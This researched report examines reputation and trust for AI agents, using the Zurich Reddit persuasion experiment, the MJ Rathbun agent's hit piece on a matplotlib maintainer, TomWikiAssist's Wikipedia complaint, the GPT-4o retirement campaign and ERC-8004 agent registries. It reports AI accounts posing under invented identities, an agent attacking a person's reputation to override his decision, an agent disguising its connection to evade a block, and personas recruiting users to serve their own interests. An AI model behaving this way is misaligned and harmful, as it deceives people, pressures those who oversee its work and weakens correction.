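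Knowing which model is behind an agent can also affect trust, even when the agent's behavior gives no reason for it. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had agents from up to five model families play cooperative games. When the agents could see one another's model family, they preferred partners with the same label as their own and used 55% more text on average to reach a decision. Hiding the labels solved the problem. People may also react to knowing that an agent is an AI. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people showed less trust and cooperation when they knew their opponent was a language model.

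A researcher could separate these kinds of trust by letting suppliers deal with the same agent several times and then telling each supplier about one change, whether to the firm, the agent's name or the model. The deposit each supplier demanded before the next deal would show how much trust it had lost.

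## AI agents as advocates: the Reddit persuasion experiment and agents arguing their own case

Unlike a supplier with a regular buyer, someone arguing in an online forum may never meet the same reader again. They could still gain from a reputation if a good record makes readers more likely to believe them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit, where each account's record is public.

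### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the forum r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a *delta* to anyone whose comment changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes a system that skipped posts requiring knowledge of events after 2023. For each remaining post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

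*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team launched 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their comments from other users. The remaining 13 kept posting, with a combined 10 to 15 comments a day. In all, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

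The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the models worked from | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Community-aligned | Further training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | | 2.7% |

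For the personalised condition, another model guessed the poster's traits from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that this model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The profiling may have had no effect, since the gap between 16.8% and 18.0% could easily be due to chance. Other research on personalisation has produced conflicting results, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites large experiments in which filling answers with facts mattered more than personalising them.

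The accounts also used invented identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that 42.9% claimed some personal, professional or demographic identity.

### Whether the AI accounts really beat humans

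The researchers concluded that their accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people. Their human baseline credited a comment with any delta awarded later in the thread below it, which favoured humans. But it also averaged over everyone who replied to a post, including people who left brief, careless replies, while the AI accounts posted only the one selected from 16 drafts. A fairer comparison is with the forum's experts, users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Among them, the personalised condition would rank in the 98th percentile and the community-aligned condition in the 75th.

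The researchers also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. Posters who found a reply irritating or unconvincing might have been more likely to delete their posts. If the three conditions were about equal in size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the accounts would have earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

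The invented identities are harder to correct for. A poster who gave a delta to an account posing as a trauma counsellor may have been responding to the counsellor's invented experience. The experiment had no condition in which the accounts told the truth about themselves, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from argument and how much from lying. A delta also records only what someone felt at the end of a discussion. A reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) doubted that these changes of mind carry over into people's lives, and the researchers did not follow up with the posters to find out.

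### Karma and deltas as recorded reputation

The accounts collected more than 10,000 karma, the score o1 had tried to build up for the AI Village. Karma and deltas are both records of reputation that a stranger can look up before deciding whether to take someone seriously. Karma shows roughly that people liked what an account wrote, while deltas show that it changed minds. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, reported totals ran from 6 to 12 deltas per account.

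It is unclear whether this record helped the accounts persuade anyone. The released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so an account almost always addressed a stranger who had only that one comment to judge it by. If deltas made later comments more convincing, each account's success rate should have risen over the four months. The researchers could have checked this but did not report doing so.

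Reddit eventually banned all the accounts, which made their karma and deltas useless. The ban did the researchers little harm because they had wanted data and had no further use for the accounts.

### How the experiment came to light

The researchers reported that the forum's users never said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit's systems, however, had stopped most of the accounts early on. The moderators learned of the experiment only on 17 March 2025, when the researchers told them. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April and complained to the university.

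The university had formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Then Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. Its ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding, and the committee plans stricter reviews.

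The researchers never publicly named themselves, so most of the damage to reputation fell on others. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University research lab on online communities, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots. A real trauma counsellor may now find it harder to be taken seriously there.

### Newer evidence on AI persuasion

Later experiments avoid many of these problems because participants consented and researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human. The strongest is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covered 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a person who argued for it. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in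 a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the topics and had eight paid hours to prepare.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This barely helped, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it take a minute and a half over each, like the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words almost at once, so its advantage seems to come from delivering more information in the same time. A person can take all evening over one forum reply, so the AI's speed may matter less in a single thread, though it would matter more across hundreds.

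AI can also change what people do. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. In the earlier experiment, where a chat with ChatGPT did not affect donations, the AI only gave advice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions.

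*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) looked at whether such effects last. In two trials with about 1,650 Americans, a chatbot reduced political polarisation, and the effect persisted after a month. But paid humans and a plain text reduced polarisation about as much.

### MJ Rathbun's attack on a volunteer

Unlike the AI in the Zurich experiment and the later trials, which argued for what people chose, an agent called MJ Rathbun argued for itself in February 2026. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month, and the agent proposed a small change to make it run faster. Shambaugh declined the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners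 to learn on.

The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking him by name. It had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy, and it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The post included some invented details. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised and went on offering code to other projects.

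Its operator came forward anonymously soon afterwards and said the agent's instructions were to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and told the agent to "act more professional" only after people had complained.

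The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that stores an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. The version the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He found that the agent had been active for 59 hours straight and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time. According to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh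 later still thought the operator's claim to have been hands-off was more likely true than not.

Even if he is right, the attack is weak evidence that the agent wanted influence for its own sake. Its job was to get code accepted, and its character file included an instruction to fight back, so it had an obvious reason to pressure whoever refused the code. But it did attack a person's reputation to get past his decision, without needing anyone to suggest that tactic.

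About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. Most of these appeared where someone had linked directly to its blog, whereas readers of his own post or the full discussion usually took his side. The agent's version may have persuaded people who read it first, or the people who shared the link may have already sympathised with the agent. Either way, the agent won supporters even though it had no following or record of good work.

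In its coverage of the attack, the technology news site Ars Technica published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh calls this an example of reputation working, since readers knew whom to blame and the site had a good name to protect. MJ Rathbun's operator had no public name at stake and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent had almost no standing to lose when it stopped posting on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but its accusations are still attached to Shambaugh's name.

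### TomWikiAssist's complaint against its ban

An agent called TomWikiAssist, or Tom, began editing Wikipedia a few weeks later. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers noticed AI-written text in a new article on 6 March. Tom admitted to being an agent running on Claude, and an administrator blocked it as an unapproved bot. One editor had posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding. The string worked the first time but failed a few days later, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code.

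Blocked users can normally still write on their own discussion pages. Tom used its page to accuse the editor of harassment and of calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also asked any uninvolved editor to file a formal complaint for it, because it was blocked from doing so itself. Administrators then blocked it from that page too. The only sympathy mentioned in The Wikipedian came from another agent, on Moltbook, whereas GPT-4o had human users who campaigned for it.

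TomWikiAssist gave its side in a blog post, *The Interrogation* (2026). It called the block fair but objected to what followed, especially the questions about who was behind the agent. It did not mention its complaint against the editor. According to the post, the operator had set a general direction, and the agent picked the articles and published them without review.

The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial software company, told reporters that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought Tom could add them. He had asked it to work on articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that he also admitted he "might have suggested" that Tom write about its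 experience. So the protest was probably at least partly his idea, although Tom seems to have chosen the arguments.

Some Wikipedia editors suspected a hoax, but one replied that they would have to respond in the same way to an agent and to a person posing as one. Others wanted to find a human who could answer for the edits. The articles had citations and at least one was competent, but Tom got no lasting credit for them because Tom had not shown, as a human newcomer might over several months, that the editors could rely on it.

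### Whether an advocate needs a trusted speaker

People can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever makes it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and labeling the author as an AI or a human, or naming no author, made no significant difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot with an AI label moved opinions by 13.1 points, and one without by 12.6. These results suggest that disclosure makes an AI little or no less persuasive when it argues about policy, though charities seem to lose donations when they disclose AI use. Neither study included a trusted speaker, so the results don't show whether trust would make an AI more persuasive.

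The Zurich accounts also used false identities as well as arguments. They claimed to be a counsellor or a survivor, which gave them credibility that a real person would have had to earn. An invented personal history can take the place of a reputation, at least in a conversation too short for anyone to check it.

How long the effect must last also matters. A petition signature or a donation still counts after the person's enthusiasm fades, so an advocate seeking either can use an account once and discard it. The same is true of a vote if the conversation takes place the day before. A campaign that needs people to stay convinced for years has to keep talking to them, which is easier if they remember the speaker and want to listen.

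Experiments also give the advocate an audience, since participants are paid to read what it writes. In ordinary life, getting a hearing is often the hardest part. The iLands agents could reach any inbox but rarely got an answer, and lobbyists lose business when they lose access to a politician who used to take their calls. On social media, a new account has to get past the platform's filters and rules. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube fact-checker that openly identified itself as an AI. Many of its early comments disappeared until its makers left out links and waited several hours between posts.

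An operator with many accounts can accept such losses. Since 13 of the 34 Zurich accounts survived the first two weeks, keeping 100 accounts active at that rate would mean opening about 260. An AI can write for all of them, so the work is mainly in registering them. Platforms can add to this work by requiring a minimum account age or karma score, which means a reputation can help an account gain access even if readers never look at it.

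Many accounts can also make it look as if lots of people agree, which a single trusted speaker can't do. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, and *The Moltbook Illusion* concludes from their timing that one person controlled them. The comments were more varied than one would expect from a single source, which is weak evidence against this. If the conclusion is right, a reader who saw all four accounts agree would have counted one person's opinion four times. The Zurich experiment did not test this tactic, because its accounts rarely posted in the same thread.

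So far, people who spread AI-made falsehoods do not seem to depend on throwaway accounts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that accounts behind misleading AI-made posts were less active than those behind other misleading posts, but had still posted an average of 55,150 times over their lifetimes. A few very active accounts may explain much of that average, but many of the others probably had followers they could lose.

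Throwaway accounts weaken the main reason to be honest with strangers. In the earlier example of repeated deals, the buyer gained by cheating once future deals were worth too little. An operator who expects to lose an account within weeks has almost no reason to protect its reputation, and a ban on the account does not affect the operator. Shambaugh wants rules requiring AI agents to be identified and each one tied to a person liable for it. Without such rules, outsiders have relied on voluntary disclosure. The Zurich researchers reported themselves, MJ Rathbun's operator came forward but stayed anonymous, and Tom gave Jacobs's name without being asked.

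The administrator who blocked Tom also told ForkLog that its honesty had made it easy to ban, which gives other agents a reason to hide. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and disguised its connection to look as if it came from ordinary homes. It stopped editing and they blocked it, but the block would not stop its operator from opening another account.

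## GPT-4o: users who opposed a model's retirement

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, over 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it.

GPT-4o was a chat assistant, not a public-facing agent. Its supporters had mostly come to know it through private conversations in ChatGPT, where it had no followers or mailing list, rather than through public work such as its brief stint in the AI Village. OpenAI made the model, ran the service and collected the subscriptions, so it controlled all four layers. The case can show whether attached users can delay a company in that position, but not what donors would do if a charity replaced Ada, or what an agent with its own audience would do to keep that audience.

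### Two retirements in six months

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | GPT-5 was its most advanced model |
| Later in August 2025 | Brought GPT-4o back for paying users | Some needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced a second retirement | Newer models had improved, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day |
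| 13 February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, except in some organisations' custom assistants | It wanted to concentrate on the models most people use |

The last three reasons come from OpenAI's (2026) announcement. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

The first time OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it gave no warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked the model to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back. He added that the company would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to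 keep it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time. The previous November, VentureBeat reported that the company had announced no schedule for removing it. Campaigners say in *Why Keep4o / Timeline* that OpenAI promised in a December email that the model would stay. PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for street protests in San Francisco and other cities. On 28 February, after the model had gone, just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes.

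The main petition began in April 2025, before the first removal. It had more than 22,000 signatures after the final removal, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*, and 23,930 by October 2026. Campaigners first wanted the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it, and finally asked the company at least not to delete it. A petition for the weights had only 472 signatures by October 2026.

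Campaigners also disputed the 0.1% figure because free users could not choose GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. If OpenAI's figure includes free users and one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users, so nearly all subscribers would still have been using something else on a typical day.

### What users said they would lose

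In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it expressed. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6.3% expressed both.

The 13% probably overstates how many people needed the model for work. Only 3.7% of all posts mentioned productivity, so most of the posts in the 13% seem to be about feeling respected or understood. A few enthusiasts also had a large influence on the results, since the ten busiest of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

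Wu collected a much larger sample of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to code each post for up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. It found at least one reason in 22,879 posts.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
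| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help or a history of working together | 11% |

These shares are provisional because Wu has so far published checks on only 200 posts, for which other models and one person repeated the coding of reasons. Both studies cover only people who used the campaign's hashtag, who were probably more attached to GPT-4o than most ChatGPT users were. People who needed the model mainly for work may have complained less because they could switch to another one.

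Some users had named their assistant but did not think it could survive a change of model. One of them told OpenAI, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user still had the account and could have asked GPT-5 to answer to the name Rui, but was attached to GPT-4o's manner and had no way to keep it. Neuro-sama's fans, by contrast, mostly accepted upgrades as part of the character's growth.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to other models, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. This resembled the silent swap in Ada's experiment. Some users noticed and protested, so keeping the GPT-4o name was not enough for them, but nobody knows how many others didn't notice the change.

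### What the protest achieved

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time 190 days after the first, so the protest gained its supporters about six more months with the model. OpenAI said that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It then gave these improvements as one of its reasons for retiring GPT-4o.

The amount of protest does not explain why the first campaign worked and the second failed. Wu found that #keep4o posts were most frequent around the February retirement, which OpenAI did not reverse. But counting hashtag posts leaves out part of the August backlash, which also included people who simply thought GPT-5 was worse.

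Commercial interest explains the difference better. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* attributes the August reversal to requests from paying customers, and only paying customers got the model back. Suppose 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month would cancel without GPT-4o, and running it costs $1 million a month. Keeping the model would preserve $2 million a month in subscriptions, more than it costs to run. If newer models win over 70,000 of these subscribers, the other 30,000 bring in only $600,000 a month, so the company saves money by retiring GPT-4o even if they are as attached to it as ever.

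OpenAI may also have felt sympathy for its users. That motive is hard to separate from the commercial one, because people who loved the model were likely to keep paying for it. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers cancelled in February, so how much it lost by replacing the model is unknown.

OpenAI had reasons to remove GPT-4o that its announcement left out. Families had been suing the company since August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. One employee, known as Roon, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Without the protest, OpenAI could have withdrawn the model for all users in August, before most of these lawsuits were filed.

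OpenAI continued to redirect sensitive conversations while the model remained available, despite the protest. Of the posts that made a demand, 21% opposed this redirection or other changes to the model's behaviour. Some supporters were therefore objecting to a safety measure, which supports the argument that an AI's supporters can make it harder to correct. Supporters had less influence over the redirection than over the retirement date, perhaps because giving way on it would have exposed OpenAI to more lawsuits.

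### Whether GPT-4o encouraged the campaign

A model can help a campaign to save it without wanting to survive or asking users to do anything. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o was also unusually agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it praise whatever users said and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. A model this agreeable would probably have encouraged users who said they would fight for it.

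Some evidence suggests that chatbots have recruited users for projects of their own. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), which draws on hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts, describes AI personas that persuaded users to promote the personas' interests, such as by helping to create more of them. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that such personas began to organise a project in about 30% of cases. Users pasted messages from their AI into forums, sometimes so that it could talk to another user's AI. One joked that they had become "copy and paste bots".

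This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was behind #keep4o. Lopez was looking for unusual accounts, so the 30% is a poor guide to ordinary users. Some of the projects also tried to move a persona from GPT-4o to Claude. A persona that could move would depend less on GPT-4o, and CivAI describes the users as the ones who wanted the transfer.

Public posts cannot show whether the idea of protesting came from the user or from GPT-4o; only their private conversations would. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of posts in Japanese and English, removed those that seemed AI-written, while Lai did not filter out automated accounts. Filtering does not resolve the matter, because a user may have asked GPT-4o to polish a post that expressed their own view, or written a post themselves after the model suggested it. GPT-4o could not have learned of its retirement in training, so the news must have entered the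 conversations through users, web searches or OpenAI's instructions.

If users agreed to let OpenAI examine their chats, it could check whether they or GPT-4o first mentioned a protest. Outside researchers could run a rougher test by having simulated users mention the retirement to GPT-4o and to a newer model, then counting how often each model proposes a protest without being asked. They have until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI will stop offering its remaining versions of GPT-4o to software developers. The test would be imperfect because those versions are older than the last one used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew from developers in February 2026.

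No published evidence shows that GPT-4o proposed the campaign. Users' affection for the model and their anger at losing the option to use it are enough to explain the protest.

### What would differ for an agent with donors or followers

GPT-4o could talk only to people who opened a chat with it, and its supporters had to find one another on Reddit and X. Ada could tell all 500 donors about its retirement in an afternoon. If Ada asked them to protest, the charity could see the request in Ada's sent messages, which would be much clearer evidence than anyone has about whether GPT-4o asked its users to protest.

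Donors would also have less reason to protest publicly. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that users campaigned because they thought their companion could not exist anywhere else. Donors who miss Ada can stop giving or give to another charity. The charity might therefore receive few complaints and notice the damage only when donations fell.

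A few people could matter much more in Ada's case. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month is worth $240 a year, so OpenAI can afford to lose any one of them. But suppose a new system would save Ada's charity $5,000 a year, and one donor who gives $6,000 a year would leave with Ada. That donor could delay the replacement with a phone call, and if the donor left, the charity would be $1,000 a year worse off even if the other 499 donors didn't care.

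When an agent is replaced, a customer halfway through an insurance claim mostly needs the new agent to have good notes. Followers who enjoy an agent's jokes are more like the users who opposed GPT-4o's retirement, because notes cannot reproduce the agent's manner.

The charity might also have no say in a model's retirement. GPT-4o's users paid OpenAI, so their cancellations hurt the company that had decided to retire the model. If Ada ran on another company's model, angry donors would hurt the charity, and the model's owner might never hear of them. OpenAI's policy is to give developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead. Developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but a charity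 with 500 donors probably could not afford it.

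## Reputation records for AI agents on public registries

When Reddit banned o1 and the Zurich researchers' accounts, their karma became useless. An agent's record could survive such a ban if it were stored somewhere no platform controlled. Since January 2026, people have been able to register AI agents on Ethereum under a standard called ERC-8004. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy, so no single company can erase an entry.

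De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and hire one another without previous dealings.

### What the registries store

The standard has three registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured their use on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

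| Registry | What it stores | Entries by 13 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, its owner, a payment wallet and a link to a file describing the agent | 173,473 agents |
| Reputation | Each rating, the rater's address, tags for what the rating measures, and whether the rater has withdrawn it | 155,300 ratings |
| Validation | Requests for an independent check of an agent's work, and the verdicts | None, as it was not yet running |

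Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs an agent that checks invoices. When the firm registers the agent, the Identity Registry creates token number 60,001 and assigns it to the firm's wallet. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the wallet. The firm links the token to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where customers can reach it.

A retailer's purchasing agent finds invoice agent number 60,001, looks up its ratings and sends it 200 invoices. The standard does not cover payment, but the retailer could use x402, a system that lets software pay for a web request in digital dollars. The invoice agent returns a list of errors. If the Validation Registry were running, the retailer could ask an independent validator to repeat the job and record a verdict.

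The retailer then posts a rating of, say, 89 with the tag "accuracy", and may attach a file with proof of payment. The Reputation Registry stores the rating under number 60,001. The retailer can later mark the rating as withdrawn but can't delete it, and anyone can add a reply, such as evidence of a refund.

The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. Anyone else can rate the agent, even if they have never hired it. An earlier version of the standard, which Ethereum still hosts, required an agent to authorise each customer's feedback when it accepted a job. This would have blocked ratings from strangers, but it might also have let an agent avoid ratings from customers who seemed likely to complain.

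Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that a real rating can be uninformative. A reviewer gave agent 54962 on Base 89.0 for accuracy after reading its registration and description and checking that it responded. These checks don't show whether the agent's answers were accurate.

### What a buyer of the token gets

Under the standard, whoever owns an agent's token owns the agent and can transfer it. Ratings are filed under the agent's number, which does not change when the token is sold, so the buyer gets every rating the agent received under its previous owner.

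When an agent is sold, the registry clears its payment wallet, which is also used to verify the agent's signatures. Quicknode explains that this stops the buyer from accidentally inheriting the previous operator's authority to sign for the agent. The buyer then has to authorise a wallet, which leaves a public record that a careful customer can use to discover that the agent has a new owner.

The buyer may not get the agent that earned the ratings. According to another Ethereum proposal, ordinary tokens are a poor way to transfer an agent's model, memory and character. The bookkeeping firm could sell number 60,001 but keep its software, and the buyer could then run a worse model under the same number.

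An owner can also change an agent's model without selling anything. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, an AI developer objected that the agent's recorded identity does not include its language model, although the model can greatly affect how the agent behaves. Validators could help by checking cryptographic proof that a specific model produced a specific answer, but Alchemy reports that the Validation Registry was withdrawn for rework.

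A counter-proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would make the tokens non-transferable, so that nobody could sell a reputation to a successor that had not earned it. An owner might get around this by selling the secret key instead. Another Ethereum proposal would make sales harder to notice by tying control of an agent to a second token, such as a collectible character. Selling that token would transfer control of the agent without changing the owner listed in the agent registry.

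Transfers of agents are common, but few look like sales of a reputation. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents in roughly two weeks. About 83% took place within a day and a half of the first registration, when hardly any agent could have earned a reputation. Some companies register agents in bulk and hand them out. For example, one account on Base passed 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens on to other addresses.

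### How far customers can trust the ratings

Most registered agents do not seem to offer a service. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed a service, or about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents in total.

Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Many ratings are routine checks by software. In Liu's sample, one automated rater posted 645 of the 980 ratings, nearly all about whether agents were online or trustworthy. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rate one another.

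Xiong and colleagues also looked for people who rate agents from many wallets. They traced the first funds in each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Unrelated reviewers could share a source, so some of those flagged may be independent. But the largest groups also rated many agents in turn with the same scores and tags, which suggests automation.

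Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. Cost may explain part of the difference, since posting a rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

Even on Ethereum, it is cheap to raise an agent's average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings of 100 needed to raise the average to a target t is

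n(t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two perfect ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. On Base, the two would cost about half a cent in total. The median agent needed only one perfect rating.

Lowering an average can be even easier, because the registry does not limit ratings to 0 to 100. Developers can use the same field for other measures, such as revenue or response time. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

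The standard's developers knew that people could post fake ratings and expected other services to filter them. Xiong and colleagues recommend building some protection into the registry itself, such as using the median rating instead of the average and requiring proof that each rating comes from a real job.

### When cheating pays

Even honest ratings may not keep an agent honest. In the earlier example of repeated deals, a buyer that cheated lost its supplier for good, but the owner of a registered agent can abandon the agent's number and register a new one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*.

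In their model, an agent's reputation F is how well customers rate it, and its record depth M is how much evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1. In each period, the agent gets an amount of business v(F, M), which increases with both F and M. In the example below, v cannot exceed 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Share of the business that the agent could steal | 0.5 |
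| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the business | 0.05 |
| kS | Stake: a deposit, as a share of the business, that the agent loses if it cheats | 0 or 0.3 |
| a | Cost per period of locking up each dollar of the stake, such as lost interest | 0.02 |
| kR | Fixed cost of starting again after cheating | 0.2 |

An agent that cheats gets (θ − kS)v − kR in that period. An honest agent earns fv and pays a × kS × v to keep its stake locked up. Leaving aside the cost of effort, cheating therefore pays more in that period if

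[θ − f − kS(1 − a)]v − kR > 0

With no stake, this becomes 0.45v − 0.2 > 0, so cheating is worthwhile when v is above about 0.44. With a stake of 0.3, the term in brackets falls to 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.156, and the threshold rises to about 1.28, which no agent can reach. Honest work also takes effort, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues calculate the business an agent brings in as v = √(F × M). A newcomer with a rating (F) of 0.9 and an M of 0.1 brings in 0.3, while an established agent with the same rating and an M of 0.9 brings in 0.9. With no stake, the newcomer would lose 0.065 by cheating and the established agent would gain 0.205. A customer who picks the agent with the longest record may therefore be picking the one with the most to gain from cheating.

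A stake of about 0.26 would be enough to prevent this in the example. Gatta and colleagues advise against requiring a larger stake than necessary, because a stake makes honest business less profitable and so gives the agent less reason to work hard for a good rating. They also find that an agent makes less effort as its rating rises, because it has less to gain from improving. Effort increases with the depth of the record.

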